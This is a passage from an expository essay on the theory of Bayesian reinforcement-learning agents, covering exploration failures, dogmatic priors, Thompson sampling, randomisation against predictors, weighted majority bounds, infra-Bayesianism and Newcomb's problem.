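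*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this happens with a small example. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount of 0.9, trying this second lever at the start raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 a round to about 0.59. But if the lever still gives 0 in round 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it always will. Another test would then lower its expected reward to at most 0.46, so the agent stops testing and won't find out if the lever starts giving 1 in round 1,000.

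Orseau's theorem covers every Bayesian agent whose prior gives weight to all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof with two environments. In the first, one action gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The other action sends the agent down a corridor where it gets no reward before it returns to the start. The later the agent enters, the longer the corridor is, so it always takes up nearly all of the future the agent cares about.

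Suppose the agent gives this environment a prior weight of 1%. The environment is deterministic, so if it is the true one, no observation can lower that weight. Staying out of the corridor would earn 0.5 a round in this environment, so the agent's best policy always has an expected reward of at least 0.005 a round. If the agent kept entering the corridor forever, its actual reward on later visits would fall towards zero. A Bayesian agent whose prior includes the true environment learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its expected reward would also fall towards zero, which contradicts the minimum of 0.005. The agent must therefore stop entering the corridor after some round.

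The second environment is identical up to that round, but afterwards entering the corridor gives a reward of 1 per round forever. The agent has seen the same things in both, so it stays out and earns 0.5 per round when it could earn 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Greater patience doesn't help, because the corridor in the first environment is always long enough to match it.

Like Putnam's sequences, this second environment is designed to defeat one particular agent. But some agents eventually perform well in all of Orseau's environments, because they never stop entering the corridor. None of them could run on a real computer, since *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that no computable agent eventually performs well in all computable environments.

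### When Bayesian agents do explore enough

Hutter also proved a sufficient condition for a Bayesian agent to be asymptotically optimal. Roughly, the agent comes to do nearly as well as possible if some single series of policies does so in every environment the agent considers, starting from the histories the agent actually produces.

The main application is to environments with finitely many situations, where the agent can get from any situation to any other and what happens next depends only on its present situation and act. The agent's effective horizon, meaning the number of rounds that carry most of the remaining weight, must also keep growing. With a discount of 0.9, the next 22 rounds always carry about 90% of the remaining weight. If the reward in round t instead has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), the next 900 rounds carry 90% of the remaining weight at round 100, and the next 9,000 rounds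 carry 90% at round 1,000. An agent with this discount can explore everything again from scratch, and the reward it gives up by doing so becomes an ever smaller share of what it still expects to earn.

In the bandit, whether the agent goes back to the arm after two failures depends on the horizon. A third pull would give up about 0.26 in expected reward. Even if it revealed the truth about the arm, there would be only a 1/17 chance of gaining 0.3 in each later round, so the pull would be worthwhile only if the later rounds were together worth more than 15 undiscounted rounds. With a discount of 0.9 they are always worth 9, so the agent never goes back. It eventually would if the horizon kept growing, because the later rounds would then be worth enough.

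### Priors that forbid experiments

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a badly chosen prior can stop a Bayesian agent from exploring at all. We start with any policy that a program can carry out, however poor. For each ordinary environment, we add a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows this policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. We then give the copies 99% of the prior weight. If the largest possible reward is 1 a round, the agent expects at most 0.01 a round from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

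Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. An obedient agent never discovers that the threat is empty. As long as it obeys, each environment and its copy predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. In Leike's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each symbol it predicts correctly in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third symbol right, although random guessing would be right half the time. The threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward.

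A dogmatic prior can be similar to an ordinary one. Solomonoff's prior has many versions because the length of a program depends on the programming language. When predicting a fixed sequence, the choice of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the predictor sees the next symbol regardless of its forecast. AIXI has no such guarantee because it sees only the results of its own actions. Leike calculates that a language that makes AIXI dogmatic with a threshold of 0.01 may need only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs.

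Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is undominated when all computable environments are possible. If a rival acts differently from a policy after some history, there is a computable environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's. Being undominated therefore doesn't distinguish Bayesian policies from even the worst policies in this setting.

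One can reasonably blame the dogmatic prior instead of the theory, because nothing the agent knew supported the threat. But objective Bayesians must then say which languages give acceptable priors. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural ones by how easily they can simulate each other, but the probabilities he was looking for turned out not to exist. Blaming the prior also doesn't answer Orseau's theorem, which holds for every prior that gives weight to all computable environments.

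### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson suggested a different way to use a posterior. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Later it updates its posterior and draws again. After two failures in the bandit, a Thompson sampler that draws every round still pulls the unknown arm with probability 1/17. These pulls will eventually restore the agent's confidence in the arm if it is good, and the agent will pull it less and less often if it is bad. The agent never stops trying the arm entirely, because the ​probability that the arm is good never reaches zero.

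In more general environments, an agent may need to follow a plan for many rounds before it learns anything. Leike's version therefore keeps each draw for a whole effective horizon. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent and the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment that its prior gives weight to. The agent may keep making large mistakes, but their probability approaches zero.

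Leike gives an intuitive explanation. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it follows the corresponding policy and gets less than predicted, which lowers that environment's weight. If it draws one that predicts too little, it may learn nothing at the time. But the true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent also keeps drawing policies that work well, and their results show that the pessimistic environment was wrong.

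A Thompson sampler can have the same prior, observations and acts as a Bayesian agent, and it also updates by Bayes' theorem. It differs only in not picking the policy with the highest expected reward, and this can lose it a lot of reward. In a case adapted from Leike's thesis, one arm always gives a reward of 0.99. One of 100 other arms always gives 1, the rest give nothing, and the agent doesn't know which of the 100 gives 1. With a discount of 0.9, a Bayesian agent takes the 0.99 and never looks for the better arm. Thompson sampling tries an average of about 50 arms that give nothing before it finds the one that gives 1. It then gains 0.01 a round on the Bayesian agent, so it needs about 5,000 rounds to catch up.

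Other agents explore on purpose. Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, stops maximising reward whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which gradually falls. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided its horizon is bounded.

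*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a reason AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour, and names Thompson sampling as a remedy. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Kim presents an agent that uses a universal prior to predict the total reward each act will bring, without modelling its environment. Kim proves that the agent's expected reward eventually comes within a small chosen margin of the best possible if its prior gives some weight to the truth. These guarantees concern eventual performance, so they don't limit how much an agent loses beforehand.

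### Which rounds count?

A Bayesian can reply that, given its beliefs, the agent in the bandit did the best it could on expected discounted reward. This is only one sense of "reward", but it is the one the agent was trying to maximise. At the start the agent expects a discounted total of about 6.02, and no other policy has a higher expected total. If half of all unknown arms are in fact good, and later rewards do matter less, it will also earn the most on average. The rival wins only on long-run average reward, and a Bayesian agent that cared about this average would never have stopped testing.

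However, the Bayesian agent's advantage can be very small. Suppose a late tester copies the Bayesian agent until it stops testing the unknown arm, takes the safe arm for another 50 rounds, and then tests the unknown arm at ever longer intervals. The late tester gives up less than 0.01 of the Bayesian agent's initial expected total, because rewards more than 50 rounds away have almost no weight.

| Policy | Expected discounted total | Long-run average if the arm is good | Long-run average if the arm is bad |
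|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent | 6.02 | 0.8 in 15 runs out of 16, otherwise 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late tester | Between 6.00 and 6.02 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Always the safe arm | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always the unknown arm | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Asymptotic optimality has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on performance in any finite number of rounds. An agent could waste its first billion rounds and still meet the standard. Leike notes the tension between discounting, which favors the present, and judging agents only by what happens in the limit.

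Whether the bandit problem counts against the Bayesian agent therefore depends on why the agent discounts. If it really cares nine tenths as much about each round as about the one before, it lost nothing it valued. If someone chose the discount just to keep the total reward finite, the agent maximised the wrong quantity. In either case, the fact that the agent did best by its own expectation is a weak defence of Bayesian agents in general, since the same is true of an agent with a dogmatic prior.

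### Traps

The other reply is that exploring forever can be disastrous. In a bandit, a bad pull loses one round's reward, but in some environments a mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or be "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. If the agent has tried a plan, such as jumping off a roof, only a few times, there is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen but in which the next attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. To be sure of doing well in that environment, the agent has to try the plan again, and the same argument applies after every further failure. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent isn't already heading for nearly maximal reward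 for ever, because that could give it a reason to stop. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37%, and of surviving 1,000, about 0.004%.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal. Given their theorem, the three consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

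An agent that falls into a trap can still be asymptotically optimal. Once every act earns nothing, all acts are equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Leike credits Toby Ord with observing that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. Regret does include the lost reward, but no agent can keep its regret low in every environment. If one of two identical doors leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to nothing for ever, any way of choosing between them does badly in at least one of the two arrangements.

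The trap argument is a good reason not to demand asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, but it doesn't justify the Bayesian agent's decision in the bandit, where another pull could do no lasting harm. Leike shows that if the harm from past mistakes fades over time, and the discount satisfies certain conditions, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The bandit meets these conditions. In the bandit, a Bayesian agent that has abandoned a good arm adds 0.3 to its expected regret every round, or 300 after 1,000 rounds.

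Being Bayesian also doesn't protect an agent from traps. It avoids a dangerous act only if its prior and observations make the danger seem likely enough, so an agent with an optimistic prior may fall into one. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its acts. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, it earned more than both its mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee depends on how much the mentor earns, so in the bandit, Mentee would be guaranteed only 0.5 a round if its mentor always took the safe arm.

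## Can an opponent who predicts the agent's choices beat it?

An agent whose opponent can predict it may do better by choosing at random. In an ordinary problem, though, a Bayesian agent gains nothing this way. After an "A" signal in the machine game with an even prior, guessing A has an expected utility of 0.8 and guessing B has 0.2, so tossing a fair coin between them has 0.5. In general, choosing act A with probability q and otherwise act B has an expected utility of

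q × U(A) + (1 − q) × U(B).

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of U(A) and U(B). Likewise, any random mixture of policies contains at least one policy whose expected reward is at least as high as the mixture's. This convexity argument assumes that the probabilities of the states stay the same however the agent makes its choice, and a predictor can make that assumption false.

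### Betting against a predictor

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, argues that a Bayesian agent can lose money indefinitely to an opponent who predicts its choices. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which introduces the theory Kosoy helped develop in response, calls this example "Dutch-booking Bayesians".

Suppose that in each round a predictor hides a coin under a cup, and the agent may bet $1 that it shows heads or $1 that it shows tails. A correct bet wins $1.10. Whatever probability the agent gives to heads, at least one side of the bet looks favourable, so the agent works out which side is better and takes it. But the predictor has already done the same calculation and placed the coin the other way up. After 100 rounds the agent has lost $100. A rival that tosses a coin of its own to pick a side, and whose tosses the predictor can't foresee, wins half its bets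 and is $5 ahead on average. (At even odds it would break even.)

Putnam's construction works the same way and defeats every computable method. The rival here avoids this defeat because no calculation can predict how its coin will land.

One reader replied to Kosoy that being offered a bet is itself evidence that the other side expects to win. Kosoy had said that the agent might know, in some sense, that it was being cheated and still have no Bayesian reason to decline. Which of them is right depends on the agent's hypotheses. If they only concern how likely heads is, suspicion doesn't help, because one side of the bet will always look good. But the agent might also give a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the coin always lies opposite to its bet, and 99% to the hypothesis that the coin is placed at random. Each loss is twice as likely under the first hypothesis, so after three losses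 its probability is about 7.5%. A fourth bet then has a negative expected value on either side, and the agent stops playing, having lost $3. (Whether an agent may treat its own choice as evidence about a coin that is already in place is a matter of dispute in Newcomb's problem.)

Declining to bet limits the agent's loss, but the rival still makes 5 cents a round by tossing a coin. To match it, the agent has to toss a coin too, and a fair comparison gives it one. Tossing is then a third way to bet, besides picking either side. If the agent thinks the predictor can foresee its decisions but not its tosses, it will expect to earn more by tossing than by picking a side.

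| Policy | Average result if the coin is placed at random | If the predictor foresees decisions but not tosses | If the predictor foresees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a side by calculation | +$0.05 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Toss a coin to pick a side | +$0.05 | +$0.05 | −$1 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Kosoy answers that a Bayesian agent may toss the coin but often doesn't have to. Suppose the agent expects the predictor to place the coin at random, as it would in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Betting on heads, betting on tails and tossing then all have an expected value of 5 cents, and all three are optimal under the agent's prior. But if the agent breaks the tie by always betting on heads, it loses $1 a round.

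This is a gap in the advice to maximise expected utility, but the opponent doesn't beat every reasonable Bayesian agent. The hypothesis that an opponent can predict the agent's choices is simple, and any agent could include it before the first bet. An agent that gives it any weight will prefer tossing in the first round, provided its other hypotheses make tossing and picking a side equally good.

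Randomness can also help an agent learn what its acts are worth. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, Monderer and Tennenholtz imagine a newly married man, Bob, who makes his wife tea or coffee each evening before he knows her mood. Bob has no prior. On almost every evening, he wants to guarantee himself the largest possible fraction of what he would have earned had he known her mood. They prove that no deterministic policy achieves this for every pattern of moods and rewards, even if Bob sees her mood afterwards, but a random policy does with high probability.

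For example, suppose Nature predicts Bob and makes his wife cheerful whenever he makes tea and tired whenever he makes coffee, and both combinations earn him 1. Coffee on a cheerful evening might have earned 10, in which case he should always make coffee, or tea on a tired evening might have earned 10, in which case he should always make tea. If Bob is predictable, he never sees either of these untried combinations, but if he sometimes chooses at random, he eventually will. If he wants the highest guaranteed reward rather than the highest guaranteed fraction, a deterministic policy is enough.

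### The weighted majority algorithm

Computer scientists have proved similar results about prediction. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky examines one that appears to contradict his view that noise cannot improve a decision.

An agent has to predict a series of yes-or-no outcomes with the help of n experts, who may all be unreliable. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the agent adds up the weights of the experts who say "yes" and of those who say "no", and predicts the answer with the larger total. It then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

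Suppose the best expert makes m mistakes. Whenever the agent is wrong, experts with at least half of the total weight were wrong too, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes by the agent, the total weight is at most n × (3/4)^M. The best expert still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. So (1/2)^m ≤ n × (3/4)^M, and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n).

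With 16 experts, the best of whom is wrong 10 times, the bound is 2.41 × 14, or about 34 mistakes.

In the randomised version, the agent predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". Let F be the share of the weight that is wrong in a given round. The agent then makes a mistake with probability F, and the total weight is multiplied by 1 − F/2. The final weight is therefore n times the product of these factors, and again it is at least (1/2)^m. Taking natural logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − x) is at least x, we find that the sum of F/2 over all rounds is at most ln n + m ln 2. The sum of F is the expected number of mistakes, so

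expected mistakes ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

With the same 16 experts, this is about 19.

The deterministic agent does worst in rounds where the experts who are wrong hold slightly more than half of the weight. It is then certain to make a mistake, and those experts together lose as little weight as possible. In the same round, the randomised agent has almost an even chance of being right.

### Who may see the random bits?

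Yudkowsky accepts both proofs but says the randomised agent isn't making better predictions. If someone recorded its random bits in advance and gave a copy to whoever chooses the outcomes, the agent would make the same predictions, but the better bound would no longer hold. The improvement therefore depends on assuming that an adversary knows everything about the agent except those bits.

If no opponent is predicting the agent's choices, randomising usually makes the agent less accurate. Suppose experts with 70% of the weight say "yes", and "yes" is correct 70% of the time in such rounds. Following the weighted majority is right 70% of the time, while predicting in proportion to the weights is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. One reader of the essay simulated experts whose errors were independent, and the randomised version did worse on average. Both versions made far fewer mistakes than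 their bounds allowed.

He also objects that comparing upper bounds doesn't show which algorithm is better. Proving that one algorithm makes at most 1,000 errors and another at most 100 doesn't make the second better, because someone may later prove that the first makes at most 90.

That is true of these two bounds, but later work shows that the worst-case gap is real. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) proved that the lowest expected number of mistakes a randomised agent can guarantee is half the lowest number a deterministic agent can guarantee, apart from terms that become negligible.

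If the best expert is wrong a quarter of the time, a randomised agent can get its error rate close to 25% in the long run, but a deterministic agent can guarantee only about 50%, which is twice the best expert's rate and no better than blind guessing. In the simplest example, one expert always says "yes" and the other always says "no". An adversary can make a deterministic agent wrong in every one of 100 rounds, although one of the experts is wrong in at most 50 of them. The agent's regret is then at least 50, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

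Yudkowsky's point about the random bits still holds, because the factor of two disappears if the adversary can see them. The remaining dispute is about how often a decision-maker should plan for an adversary.

### Aaronson and Steinhardt

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed, in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, that randomness never helps when the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, and he gave the convexity argument for this. But he said that people who write programs usually have little idea what inputs to expect, and want the program to work anyway.

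In his example, a string contains 1,000 bits, of which exactly 250 are 1s. The 1s are either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. A deterministic method may have to look at 251 bits, because for any fixed order, some string shows only 0s in the first 250 looks. If we look at bits at random, each look has a 1/4 chance of finding a 1, so four looks are enough on average.

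Several readers complained that Aaronson was comparing a worst case with an average. A method that looks at the two halves alternately, in a fixed order, also finishes quickly on average if every permitted string is equally likely. But that average is over strings, so it depends on a belief about which strings will turn up, whereas Aaronson's is over his own random choices and is the same for every string.

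Yudkowsky proposed replacing the term "worst case" with a description of an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything except the random bits. That description makes the worst case sound rarer than it is. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, is slowest on an already sorted list if it always splits the list at the first item. Such lists are common and occur without an adversary. Splitting at a random item removes the problem. Yudkowsky could answer that a programmer who expects sorted lists can split at the middle item instead, and he did argue that an environment with enough structure to cause trouble usually has structure worth exploiting. Aaronson replied that finding a good deterministic replacement is often hard, and sometimes nobody knows how to do it.

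Steinhardt sided with Aaronson, pointing out that a player can lose at rock-paper-scissors to someone who is better at the game without being a superintelligence. Choosing at random stops the losses immediately. Yudkowsky agrees with this advice, but adds that the random player still wins only a third of the time and does better only because the alternatives are so bad.

Steinhardt's other examples have no opponent. To find out whether a job-training programme raises earnings, researchers assign people to it at random, because any other method might favour those who would have earned more anyway. The convexity argument implies that, under any given prior, some fixed assignment would be at least as informative. But finding it would require a model of everything else that affects earnings, and researchers often run a trial because they don't have such a model.

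Steinhardt also mentions the P versus BPP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the input's length). BPP is the corresponding class for programs that may use random bits and must answer correctly with high probability on every input. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to be equal, because they think a deterministic program can imitate random bits well enough, but nobody has proved it. He argues that if randomness were never useful, the answer should have been easy to find.

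The open problem shows that removing randomness from a program is not routine. But it is weaker evidence against an ideal Bayesian agent, because both classes are defined by running time, which does not limit an ideal agent.

### Guarantees for every sequence

An agent's expected reward under its prior is an average over the sequences it thinks might occur. The regret guarantees that Steinhardt prefers hold for every sequence, but they only compare the agent with a chosen class of rivals. *On Bayes Methods for On-Line Boolean Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Helmbold and Panizza, 1998) calls such bounds "relative". It notes that a guarantee about the number of mistakes alone would be uninteresting, because no method can do better than random guessing on all sequences.

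One agent can have both kinds of guarantee. Suppose a Bayesian agent believes that someone produced the outcomes by picking one expert at random and reversing each of that expert's predictions with a fixed probability below one half. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that this agent's best predictions are those of a weighted majority algorithm. If the assumed probability of reversal is 1/3, a mistake is half as likely as a correct prediction, so each mistake halves an expert's weight. The deterministic algorithm is therefore a Bayesian agent, and its bound of 34 mistakes holds even if its beliefs about the experts are false. The randomised version in effect draws an expert from the same posterior and follows that expert for one round, much as Thompson sampling does.

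For some ways of scoring predictions, a Bayesian agent's total loss can exceed that of the best forecaster in a group by only a fixed amount, even if the agent makes no random choices. Suppose 16 forecasters state probabilities for each outcome in a sequence, and each forecast loses −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. A Bayesian agent with equal prior weights averages the forecasts by their posterior weights. It gives the whole sequence at least 1/16 of the probability that the best forecaster gave it, so its total loss is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits more than the best forecaster's. This limit holds for sequences of any length, including those chosen by an opponent who predicts the agent's forecasts.

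The agent can do this because it can hedge its forecasts. Against the predictor with the hidden coin, a forecaster who says 50% loses exactly one bit whichever side is up, while a bettor who wants to play has to pick a side and can be wrong every time.

A regret guarantee has a weakness when the opponent reacts to the agent. Suppose the coin-tossing rival plays 100 rounds and the hidden coin shows heads 55 times. In hindsight, always betting on heads would have won 55 bets, but if the agent had actually done so, the coin would have shown tails every time. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the usual goal of low regret as relatively modest because it accounts only for what a different choice would have earned in a given round, not for how the opponent would have responded later.

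### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose environments are too complex for them to describe. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this the most realistic setting, because simulating the real world would take so much computation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified, while a Bayesian hypothesis has to give one for everything the agent might observe.

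Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define an imprecise belief as a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions, which therefore includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. For a set Ψ and a reward f, the expectation is the lowest that any member gives:

E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all distributions μ in Ψ.

The agent chooses the policy for which this worst-case expectation is highest. If the set has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility.

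In the coin game, an agent that knows nothing about the predictor can use the set of all probabilities of heads from 0 to 1. Betting on either heads or tails has a worst-case expectation of −$1. Tossing a coin to pick a side has an expectation of 5 cents whatever the probability of heads, so the agent tosses. An agent that gives heads a single probability of one half is indifferent between the three options. Kosoy notes that the worst-case choice is also optimal under the prior an opponent would use in equilibrium, but the worst-case rule excludes other choices that are optimal under that prior and that the opponent could exploit.

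The full theory also has a rule for updating that keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. An agent that uses a set of distributions can abandon a good plan if it considers only the worst case from the present moment on. The theory therefore adds to each distribution a number representing the value of possibilities the agent's observations have ruled out.

### Insurance against bad worlds

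*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities within these ranges each round. The agent always takes the second arm, because its lowest possible chance of paying is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

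The Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme combination, and some of them took the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range would also have chosen the second arm. The result therefore shows that a Bayesian agent can lose if it has a bad prior, but not that every reasonable Bayesian agent loses. The infra-Bayesian agent also has a weakness, since it would stay with the second arm even if the first had given more reward for a thousand rounds.

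A second experiment measured how much reward this caution loses. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the arm with the higher expected reward.

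| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of a risky world | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of a safe world | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 99% sure of a safe world | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly every world was safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. In a safe world the worse arm earns 0.4 less per round, so taking it 99 times gives a regret of 39.6.

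A Bayesian agent with a moderate prior can get the same protection against catastrophe. The reported figures are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If that is right, the arm that usually gives more reward has the higher expected reward only for an agent that thinks a risky world is less than 4% likely. A Bayesian agent that thought it more likely would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one, so the experiment shows an advantage only over agents that were almost sure they were safe.

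### Learning against an adversary

An infra-Bayesian agent can earn more in a friendly environment if some of its hypotheses are more specific. In the robust bandit problem, which Kosoy introduced under the name "imprecise bandits", each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every arm. One hypothesis is true, and in each round an adversary may choose any distribution from the set for the arm the agent has pulled. The agent's regret after T rounds is

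T × V − the agent's expected total reward,

where V is the highest worst-case reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis. The agent is thus compared with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose we add to the two-armed test the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with a probability of at least 0.65. If this is true, an agent with low regret must eventually average about 0.65 or more, whereas the earlier agent might have averaged only 0.4. If it is false, the agent still averages at least about 0.4. Appel and Kosoy point out that the same is true in general of agents with low regret on every hypothesis, so an agent can plan for an adversary and still profit when there isn't one.

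They prove that regret can grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, T, in a class of robust bandits with linear rewards and in a robust form of reinforcement learning with finitely many situations and acts. If regret were 10√T, for example, the agent would fall short by an average of 0.1 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 a round over a million. By contrast, Aryal and colleagues report that the regret bounds for their agent grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

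Appel and Kosoy's algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give one that runs in polynomial time for a special case, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the chosen arm with the average outcome. A simpler version of their method works as follows:

1. Keep a set of the average outcomes that seem possible for each arm.
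2. Pull the arm whose worst case within this set is best, and keep pulling it for a block of rounds.
3. Average the outcomes, and enlarge the set if the average falls outside it.

The agent never has to learn the whole hypothesis, because outcomes that the adversary could choose but never does don't reduce its reward. This version's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), and the full algorithm's roughly as √T. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is known to be the limit. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

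## Do Newcomb's problem and its relatives defeat Bayesian agents?

A predictor can also reward an agent for being predictable. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor examines the agent and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Agents who take only the opaque box then average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and agents who take both average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

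The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already filled them. Whether or not the million is there, an agent who takes both gets $1,000 more than it would have by taking only the opaque box.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two sides' formulas for expected utility in a common form. Let K stand for the facts that the act can't affect, such as the contents of the box. In simplified form, the expected utility of an act A is

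Σ P(K|A) × u(K, A) in evidential decision theory, and

Σ P(K) × u(K, A) in causal decision theory.

An evidential agent treats its own act as evidence about what is in the box, so it compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. A causal agent uses the same probability of the million for both acts, which makes taking both boxes worth $1,000 more whatever that probability is, so it takes both. At a probability of one half, for example, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that the two theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

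Both agents hold their beliefs as probabilities and update them by Bayes' theorem. They can agree on every probability in the problem and still disagree about which ones to use when calculating expected utility. In the machine game their formulas give the same result, because guessing A is no evidence that the machine is type A. Newcomb's problem therefore tests the formula for expected utility rather than Bayesian updating, and the winner is a Bayesian agent whichever formula does better.

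### Are richer agents wiser?

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they aren't rich. David Lewis, a two-boxer, discussed this taunt in 1981. In 2012, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned it into an argument that causal decision theory commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse, since one-boxing has the higher average return and everyone can see this in advance.

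| Contents of the opaque box | Reward for taking one | Reward for taking both | Share of one-boxers who face it | Share of two-boxers who face it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 99% | 1% |
| Nothing | $0 | $1,000 | 1% | 99% |

Causalists reply that this argument compares people who had different opportunities. In either row of the table, the agent who takes both boxes does better. One-boxers are richer only because they are usually in the first row. Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich.

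In 2008, Frank Arntzenius tried to turn the argument against evidential agents. In a version of his example with simple stakes, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. Whichever she is told, an evidential agent backs the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she wins and loses less if she loses. She loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causal agent backs the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. But evidentialists can give the same reply as causalists, since among gamblers told they will win, those who back the Red Sox earn more.

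In 2019 Ian Wells constructed a series of choices in which an evidential agent is certain to end up poorer than a causal one, supposedly despite equal opportunities. Ahmed answered that the two agents have different expectations about themselves, so they don't face the same problem. Each side appeals to unequal opportunities when its own agents are poorer, and comparing earnings alone seems unlikely to settle the dispute.

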